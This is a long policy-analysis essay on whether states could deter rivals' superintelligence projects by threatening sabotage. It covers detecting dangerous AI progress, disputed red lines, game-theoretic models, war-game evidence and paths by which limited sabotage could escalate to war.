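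Keeping spare chips would shorten the delay further, but leaving a fifth of a $40 billion site idle ties up $8 billion in equipment that will be out of date within a few years. Developers could also divert compute from experiments and from serving customers, which together use most of it. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only a small part of that on the final training of the models it released. A company that lost a large site could stop its experiments, turn some customers away and finish its most important training run, but it would lose revenue and start its next model later.

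## Whether a rival could recognise the danger in time

A government able to destroy a rival's data centre or ruin its training run would still have to decide when to do it. If it acts too early, it attacks a project that isn't yet dangerous and may never become so, and other countries will regard the attack as unprovoked. If it waits too long, the rival will already have the model and can run copies of it on a few chips elsewhere.

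Suppose an attack would do a government 30 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade, whether or not the project was dangerous, and leaving a dangerous project alone would do it 100 units. If the attack is sure to work, it makes sense whenever the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds 30%. A government that fears superintelligence more will act on weaker evidence. If it put the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone at 1,000 units, it would attack at any chance above 3%.

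### What Arnold thinks a rival could see

In an essay in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, expects governments to misjudge a rival's progress in AI. In his hypothetical example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead and sabotages what turns out to be a nationwide cloud service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

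A rival can most easily watch compute, chips and data centres. Arnold thinks progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. A few researchers can develop such ideas without ordering equipment or building anything. He would also have intelligence services follow skilled staff and energy, but he doubts that even a complete list of things to watch would be enough.

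His main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than comparable American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But DeepSeek had previewed R1 two months earlier and published a technical report on the underlying model in December 2024, so the officials had overlooked public information. This weakens the example, though a company that feared sabotage would not publish such information.

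Arnold's second concern is speed, which makes it riskier to wait for better information. Each side also knows the other is under this pressure, so each may want to strike first.

A rival would also have many organisations to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks China can monitor American laboratories more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can examine those models.

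Finally, spying can itself provoke a conflict. A spy who copies research plans to find out how far a rival has got could also use them to catch up, and the victim can't tell which was intended. States may also mislead one another, since one that fears sabotage will want to seem less advanced than it is. AI companies often want to seem more advanced, because investors reward progress, so a foreign analyst may have to reconcile conflicting accounts from a government and a company.

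Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency measures to prevent such mistakes. Arnold replies that some of the tools they have in mind don't exist yet and may not until after the dangerous point has passed.

### The dispute over red lines

Better information would help a government only if it could recognise a dangerous development. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, and no single improvement seems worth a war, so a country could reach superintelligence without any one step provoking its rivals. They call this the "salami slicing problem". They also say that a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous a system was even if its developer worked in the open.

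David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja summarise. Even if an intelligence recursion could serve as a threshold, it might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is the recursion, when AIs do the research with no humans involved. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to interrupt it. If that red line proved too late, states could agree on earlier ones and use inspections to enforce them.

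Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line needn't be precise, though they accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly.

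The cyberattack example shows that a state can deter others without saying exactly how it will respond. But everyone would know if hackers shut down the American power grid. With AI, the threatening state may not know what its rival has done. Being vague about its response doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because a rival that can't tell which projects will be left alone has more reason to hide them all. Courts can use vague words because they hear evidence from both sides before they decide.

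### How far AI research is automated

By their own accounts, the leading developers have not crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor with no human help, and states, "We are not there yet". But Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

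OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. It is hard to tell from these figures whether OpenAI has an intern that can work for days or an assistant that fails at half of the tasks that take an afternoon, because each description is accurate for some tasks.

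The most thorough outside investigation was at Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But the estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

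METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR's researchers were invited experts, and Anthropic's staff answered their questions. A foreign intelligence service would probably see less of the evidence, and it would have nobody to explain it.

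Anthropic has also unintentionally tested how easy it is to recognise a red line. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting it requires two conditions. Progress must reach, or be expected by the company to reach, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than extra compute, must also be a plausible cause.

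In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that it already had.

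Anthropic wrote this threshold and could see all the relevant data, yet informed people disagreed by months about when the company had crossed it. This counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion that states could fall back on earlier red lines, because an earlier line would have to measure partial automation in much the same way. Full automation might be easier to recognise, at least from inside the company. Outsiders might not see the change, since the same researchers could keep coming to work after their contribution had stopped mattering.

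### Whether there would be months of warning

The evidence on timing is more favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions after METR's investigation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts describe a process lasting many months, not the days or weeks that worried Abecassis.

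But a long process gives a rival warning only if the rival recognises that it has started. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is. Its current methods also produce different estimates of when AI will replace human researchers, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. A government that timed an attack using such forecasts could be more than a year too early or too late.

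A slow response is also more dangerous when AI improves faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that rate, a government that took eight months to notice a change and act on it would face models that could handle tasks nearly five times as long as they could when the change occurred.

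There are also reasons to think the alarm is premature. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

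Choosing a good research question is probably closer to designing a test than to finishing a coding task, so Naam's evidence deserves some weight. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same laboratory, each with respectable evidence, if one relied on benchmarks and the other on workplace data.

### Buildings, chips, test results and spies

Large construction projects are the easiest thing to observe. Analysts can use satellite images to spot a data centre under construction and count its cooling units, and American planning documents are often public. Because a large site takes a year or more to build, rivals can estimate well in advance how much compute it could hold.

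Rivals can't tell from this what the owner will do with it. Electricity use is only a little more informative. In much of today's training, a model attempts tasks while a program scores its answers, and the chips do largely the same work as when they answer customers' questions. So a company that switched half its chips from serving customers to automated research might use the same power as before.

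Chip purchases are similar evidence of capacity. Nvidia's accounts, customs records and export licences reveal a good deal about lawful sales, but smuggling leaves a large gap, as the widely differing estimates for China show. Chinese companies can also buy chips from Huawei.

Both indicators become less useful as training needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate near the bottom of the range Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A university or a bank could own a cluster of 1,200 chips. This matters less for detecting the first dangerous project, which will probably use as much compute as its developer can get, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants to stop all later ones.

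Spreading the work over many sites also makes it harder to notice, because ten medium-sized data centres attract less attention than one enormous one. Companies can already divide a training run in this way. Automated research, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to detect, may be easier to divide than training because it consists largely of separate experiments that don't need to exchange results at every step. It could therefore be harder to detect than an ordinary training run.

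Published test results come closer to measuring ability, which is what matters, but they cover only the models that developers release or choose to discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with steady progress and one sudden jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

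A reader in Beijing can learn a lot about Anthropic from its risk reports, its stock-market filing and METR's findings. Americans have no comparable sources on Chinese laboratories. The Shanghai company MiniMax said in March that its M2.7 model had handled 30–50% of its own development work, but no outside body has assessed MiniMax as METR assessed Anthropic.

Spying could fill some of these gaps. Only someone with access to a laboratory's internal communications could learn whether people still direct its research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model's weights too. But even a spy service capable of this would have the same problem as METR, because even the company's own researchers could interpret the evidence in several ways.

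### What American analysts count as dangerous

A government must also decide which abilities would alarm it. In *Red Lines*, the fullest recent American attempt, Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far it trails American AI (3 to 12 months over the past two years, by his estimate). A Chinese system that could run a cyberattack by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system could do it better.

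He sorts the dangers into three areas: physical force, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; censorship, spying and propaganda; and economic dependence on Chinese technology. His thresholds are clearest for hacking, where he distinguishes basic break-ins, attacks with several linked steps, and complex operations that need no human. In early 2026 the Chinese models he examined could help with separate stages of an attack but needed guidance for the harder ones. He thought they might stop needing it within the year. By October, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which is consistent with his forecast.

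These are better thresholds than "AGI" because someone can test for them. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, it had published only three, all weeks or months late.

The items on Remler's list don't work well as red lines for sabotage, and he doesn't propose them for that purpose. His recommendations concern testing, warnings and sharing information, and the tougher measures he mentions are economic. If each country treated his hacking thresholds as grounds for an attack, China would have had grounds first, since American models scored higher on the same tests. The list is also broad enough to include Chinese AI that makes factories more productive, which hardly anyone would consider a reason for war.

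Remler's approach also conflicts with the reasoning behind MAIM. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM wrote that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on how capable either one is. On that view, a Chinese model that can hack by itself is tolerable if American models can too. An analyst looking for dangerous abilities would raise the alarm at a different time from one looking for a widening gap.

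### Proving that something is absent

Agreed monitoring could replace some of this guesswork. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Data-centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match. Each country would get early warning of what the other was doing, without having to stop its own training. This is a weaker bargain than a limit on training, but it may be easier to accept.

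Inspectors can already count chips at a declared site, check its power supply and examine its records. Future chips could also produce cryptographic proof of how an operator had used them, without revealing the training method. With good enough records, inspectors could confirm that a declared site had done what its owner said.

Confirming that nobody is training a model at an unknown site is much harder. The best available method is to count chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and then account for each one. Some chips in China are already unaccounted for. If SemiAnalysis is right that smugglers have brought in the equivalent of 750,000 chips or more, a secret training run on 100,000 chips would need less than a seventh of them.

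Daley draws his main lesson from the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much it feared that inspectors would spy, rather than a scientific calculation. The two countries signed a partial ban that year, which left out underground tests.

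Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose at random which to investigate. Three inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven a 14% chance. If five of the tremors had been tests, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. A country developing a bomb usually wants to test repeatedly, which gives inspectors several chances to catch it, but a country that secretly trains a dangerous model may need to do so only once.

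Daley argues that better technology won't remove the trade-off, because the access that reassures one country also reveals the other's secrets. If inspectors use AI to get more from the same records, they will detect more cheating but also learn more about unrelated matters. The inspected country may then restrict what it shares, and the treaty's opponents in the other country can cite the remaining doubt as a reason to demand more access.

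He also limits his proposal to a world in which neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its own lead to become permanent would gain nothing from warning its rival. Monitoring therefore becomes harder to agree on as the two sides grow more afraid, even though MAIM's supporters most want it for the situation in which that fear is greatest.

### How often an alarm would be false

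Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government watches 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous, and its test is right for 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. The test flags nine of the dangerous projects, but it also flags 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two in three of its 28 alarms are false.

The test would have to be right 95% of the time for even half of its alarms to be real. METR's estimates for one company, made with that company's help, ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so a foreign intelligence service would probably be right less than 90% of the time.

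A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it was also right 90% of the time and the government acted only when both raised the alarm, about four alarms in five would be real. But the government would then miss about two of the 10 dangerous projects, and it would lose time waiting for the second result. Many possible tests can also make the same mistakes. A large new cloud service needs buildings, power and chips, so satellite images and purchase records could both mistake it for a dangerous project.

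After one alarm, the chance that a project is dangerous is about 32%. A government willing to attack whenever that chance exceeded 30% would therefore attack after a single alarm. It would attack 19 harmless projects to stop nine of the ten dangerous ones, and the tenth would go undetected.

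## Whether the threatened state would back down or fight

A threat against an AI project works only if the project's owner would rather stop than risk an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that a state would stop. They wrote that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its programme either way. It might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Delaney was slightly more optimistic, putting the chance that American leaders would give way at 60%.

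### What stopping would cost

A simple model shows how much force the objection has. Let G be what the state gains if it finishes its project, I what it must still invest, and q the chance that a rival stops it. Let x be any further punishment from the rival, such as sanctions or damage to something other than the project. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − q)G − I − qx

If stopping brings neither gain nor loss, the threat deters only when this figure is below zero, that is, when q is greater than (G − I)/(G + x).

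If, for illustration, G is 100 and I is 10, a rival that only stops the project must have more than a 90% chance of success before the state would do better to give up. The threshold is this high because a state that continues and is sabotaged loses only the money it would have saved by stopping. If the rival also inflicts a punishment of 50, the threshold falls to 60%. Rehman and colleagues' objection is therefore very strong against a threat to stop only the project, and weaker against a threat of wider harm. But wider harm belongs on the top rungs of the escalation ladder, which MAIM's supporters hope nobody will need.

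The threat also weakens as the project goes on. Once the state has spent all the money, stopping saves nothing, and the two figures rise to 100% and 67%. A rival would therefore do best to threaten early, when it knows least about whether the project is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state needn't give up its whole programme to be safe. They would tie threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that the rival turns to less risky ones. If that worked, a state that complied would keep most of its AI industry and lose far less than if it were attacked. They also don't believe a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a firm response.

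The table extends the model to this reply. It shows how likely the rival must be to succeed before stopping is the better choice.

| What stopping brings | No added punishment | Added punishment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gain nor loss | 90% | 60% |
| A safer path worth 40 | 50% | 33% |
| Falling behind, at a cost of 50 | 93% | 70% |

In the last row, the rival continues its own project, so the state falls behind whether it stops by choice or by force. The middle row could describe Hendrycks and Khoja's slower path, or an agreement that both sides hold back. Offering an alternative worth 40 lowers the required chance from 90% to 50%, while threatening an extra 50 units of harm lowers it only to 60%. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, provided the state believes that the slower path is safe from attack and that its rival is taking it too.

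The model treats an attack as final, although sabotage usually only delays a project. If a state could try three times, and each attempt had a 60% chance of failing because of sabotage, all three would fail only about 22% of the time. However, the model also leaves out the danger that the AI escapes its builders' control. If a state that finished had a 30% chance of losing 100 units instead of gaining 100, G would fall to 40, and the figures in the first row would become 75% and 33%. A government that takes loss of control seriously is easier to deter, though it also needs less deterring.

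Poor intelligence makes deterrence harder, because a state that stops might be attacked anyway. If the rival is as likely to hit a harmless project as a dangerous one, the added punishment doesn't affect the state's choice, and the requirement returns to 90%.

A threatened state might also speed up. Mazarr points out that if a state can reach superintelligence before an attack arrives, it may be able to prevent the attack. He also doubts that either great power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If Chinese or American leaders agree with him, they will assume q is low and that the best protection is to finish first.

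### Why a deal might fail

War is wasteful, so two governments that understand their situation should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. Suppose they are arguing over something worth 100 units, the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 units of damage to each. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting would.

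Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, concluded that essentially two things could stop rational leaders from finding such a deal. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this theory to superintelligence and argues that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

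Private information is a particular problem for threats of covert sabotage. A government can parade its missiles, but if it proves that it can get into a rival's laboratory, the rival will find the way in and close it. The target therefore has to guess how likely an attack is to succeed. If the true chance is 80% and the punishment is 50, the target should stop, as the first row of the table shows. If its leaders think the chance is 40%, they will race because they underestimate the risk. The steps at the bottom of the escalation ladder, which Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to rely on, are also the hardest to threaten convincingly.

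A commitment problem can cause a war even when everyone knows all the facts. Suppose two equally strong states share something that yields 100 units a year for ten years. If they fight now, the winner takes everything and each loses 20 units, so war is worth 480 to each of them on average. Sharing equally is worth 500 to each, so both should prefer to share.

Suppose that one of them will have a powerful new AI after the first year, and would then win a war 90% of the time. It would then have no reason to keep sharing equally. It could expect to get 790 units by fighting over the remaining 900, so it would accept no settlement that left its neighbour more than 110. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year, the neighbour would get at most 210 in total. The neighbour does better to fight at once, while its chances are still even. The rising state would willingly promise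 an equal share for all ten years, because it would lose from the war too, but nothing could make it keep that promise once it was strong.

Commitment problems are the strongest theoretical reason to think that a state falling behind in AI might attack, and they also help explain why the threatened state might refuse to give in. Powell (2006) showed that several kinds of commitment problem have a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. One kind arises when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining strength, as in the Munich crisis of 1938. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borderlands in return for peace, and Germany occupied Prague less than six months later.

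A state that stopped its frontier AI project under threat would be less able to resist the next demand, and the state threatening it couldn't prove that there wouldn't be one. The threatened state might therefore refuse a demand that it would accept if it were sure no more would follow. In principle, the two states could reduce this problem by stopping their work in small steps, each checking the other before going further.

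Fearon's theory assumes that a shift in power will happen. *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, treats the shift as a choice. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in new military power, knowing that a rival might attack to prevent it. If the rival can see the investment clearly and would lose more from the shift than from a war, it would attack an investing state. The state knows this and doesn't invest, so there is no war. If the rival would lose more from the war, it lets the investment go ahead.

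War comes when the shift in power would be large and the rival can't tell whether it is under way. The state might then get away with a secret project, and the rival may attack on suspicion even if there is no project. In Debs and Monteiro's main example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Their theory implies that, with enough transparency, MAIM's threat of attack would prevent a dangerous project without an attack taking place. But where progress in AI is hard to observe, as Arnold describes, the same threat could lead states both to hide their projects and to attack harmless ones. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues made a similar prediction when they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

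### Which beliefs would lead to an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined three scenarios to assess how strong the pressure for a preventive attack might be. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

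Their framework depends largely on what leaders expect. An attack becomes more tempting if they foresee a shift large enough for a rival to dominate them, if they have only a limited time to prevent it by force, and if they doubt that they could cope peacefully with a stronger rival. An attack over AGI is therefore most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country's lead to last.

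A government would have to hold all of these beliefs at about the same time to have a strong reason to attack. It has little reason to if it expects to copy the technology quickly, or if it trusts its nuclear arsenal as Fearon thinks it should. If it expects to fall behind over several decades, it has time to find allies. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is therefore reasonable for a leadership that sees AI as a gradual contest, as most accounts say China's does. The estimate would be a poor guide to how a leadership would act if it had come to accept the shortest forecasts for superintelligence.

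Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how much AI could change the world might help them prepare, but it might also make them more willing to attack. Keeping quiet is hardly safer, because leaders who learn about the danger late, from a rival's sudden success, would have less time to look for an alternative to force.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, adds that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, because leaders can't rule out the worst. But it could also discourage them from taking a great risk when they don't know how large or how close the danger is.

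Burdette and Demelash thought that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM, by contrast, is mainly about a state that is behind and attacks the leader. A country that already has AGI knows that the technology works, which a follower can only suspect, and it may be better able to attack and to survive retaliation. If they are right, the greater danger may come after the race seems to be over, when a rival is about to end the winner's monopoly. The exercise that CNAS proposed to Washington, on stopping Chinese AGI, included that situation among its phases.

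### When sabotage becomes the rational choice

Other RAND researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China. His basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that the two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its policy alone.

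Invented numbers can show where a result like this comes from. Suppose each economy grows by 10 units if nobody interferes, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 unit and the victim's by 6. Each government also dislikes its rival's growth, so it values an outcome at its own growth minus half its rival's. Each cell lists the American result first and the Chinese second.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
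|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | −0.5, 7 |
| **US sabotages** | 7, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Sabotage gains each country 2 units whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 1.5 instead of 5.

In this example, the result depends on how much each government minds the other's success. If neither minded at all, sabotage would only lose them 1 unit, and neither would do it. Sabotage becomes worthwhile once a government counts more than a sixth of its rival's growth as its own loss. The example also leaves out retaliation beyond the game, such as sanctions or a small chance of war. If the expected loss from retaliation were more than 2 units, both countries would hold back. So a model in which states always sabotage each other probably depends on two assumptions: that the states are rivals, and that sabotage does little harm to the state that carries it out. Both are reasonable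 for spying and minor interference, but the second is doubtful for anything that would delay a frontier project by many months.

Root then adds three complications that each make the competition more intense and less stable: "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough, repeated play, and the chance of a pre-emptive strike. The effect of repeated play is unexpected, since repetition usually helps rivals cooperate. In the example above, a country that sabotages first gains 2 units once, then loses 3.5 in every later round if its rival responds in kind. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is above about 36%. But that calculation assumes that each round starts afresh. In a technology race, a lead gained in one round carries over to the next, and a player that expects the contest to end soon has little reason to keep cooperating.

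Root's analysis becomes more hopeful only when it adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, including misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that doesn't do what people intend. These risks could make cooperation on non-proliferation possible. Fear of a rival and fear of the technology therefore push a government in different directions, and its behaviour may depend on which is stronger.

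*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by contrast, models a race between two countries that cannot attack each other. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The advantage of being first can lock both into the faster pace. Cooperation becomes more stable if they think the dangers of haste outweigh that advantage.

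In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that comes second still benefits, because it can adopt what the first has built. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the second country to be dominated. Calculation can't settle which assumption is right, but the choice between them largely determines whether a model predicts a commercial race or a war.

### Players who fall behind

Games with human players are another kind of evidence. The largest published collection comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that academics began developing at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the lessons of 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

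Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In it, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. Teams choose before they know the others' choices, and they may keep their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

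Companies usually sided with their own governments, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call players who do this "bad losers". In one typical move, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or, failing that, to copy it. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

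Fighting never improved the outcome. It killed people and destroyed data centres and safety research. It also gave the remaining projects a strong reason to start using their AI quickly, so governments that fought to stop a reckless project sometimes made the others more reckless.

The games also provide some evidence on whether players back down. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the two sides usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did make a deal, someone often broke it. No team delayed its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

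Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war. They noticed that the side in second place tended to feel justified in attacking because it feared for its survival. They came to think that a prior agreement guaranteeing each country's independence, whoever won, was critical to a good outcome. But under Fearon's theory, a newly powerful state can't be trusted to keep such a promise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the guarantee would need technical safeguards and unprecedented cooperation on secret national projects.

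Cyber operations were common, and players seemed to think they broke fewer rules than military force did. Yet the facilitators found that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military one, possibly because players could do it in secret, whereas a visible military build-up gives other states time to respond. This is awkward for MAIM, which relies on cyber sabotage as the alternative to missile strikes.

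### Why the games prove little

These results should not be treated as forecasts. The game presents transformative AI as achievable and gives teams conditions for winning, so players start with the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash identify as most dangerous. A real government would first have to be convinced of them. The game also ends soon after the most advanced AI arrives, so a player who starts a war in the last half hour doesn't have to deal with the consequences. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

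Many of the players were students or people training to work in AI, so they weren't a cross-section of officials. All five conference games took place at Effective Altruism movement events, and the movement's members tend to worry about AI risks. Of the games with a listed location, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The finding that "China" behaved fairly consistently and took safety seriously therefore mainly reflects how other people imagine Chinese leaders.

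Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of players' moves and drew the conclusions. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They also do not say how many games ended in an attack, so readers cannot convert "quite a few" into a probability.

RAND has run its own series, the Day After AGI exercises, to help the United States prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants face an acute crisis for American security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and how to respond. Watching Americans discuss a crisis can't show whether Chinese leaders would give way.

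War games have a mixed record as predictions. In 1964, senior American officials took part in games that suggested bombing North Vietnam wouldn't make it give in. The United States began sustained bombing the next year, and North Vietnam fought on. In 1983, an American exercise called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear war with hundreds of millions of deaths, and no such war followed. A game can reveal a move that planners had overlooked, but how often players make that move is very weak evidence of how often real leaders would.

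### From a ruined training run to a war

An attacker that chooses limited sabotage presumably hopes the conflict will stay limited. But it could escalate in several ways, some of them even if neither government wants a larger war.

The victim might blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. The attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted evidence that pointed to North Korea. Western governments later blamed Russia. A third country might hope that the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would blame each other, since a conflict would slow them both. An engineer's mistake or a batch of faulty chips could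 also look like sabotage during a crisis.

Damage can also spread beyond the target. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread worldwide and disrupted shipping, drug manufacturing and other businesses. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Even an attack that stays inside one data centre could harm more than its target, because the same building may serve a training run, a hospital and an army. The victim of a strike meant to stop a dangerous model might see it as an attack that killed patients, or as the start of a wider attack on its armed forces.

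Missiles carry the most serious risk of misunderstanding. Early-warning systems can detect a launch and estimate where the missile is heading, but they can't determine what kind of warhead it carries. In January 1995, Russian operators briefly thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be an American missile, and the warning reached President Yeltsin. Congress later refused to fund a plan to put conventional warheads on submarine-launched missiles that normally carry nuclear ones, partly because Russia might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

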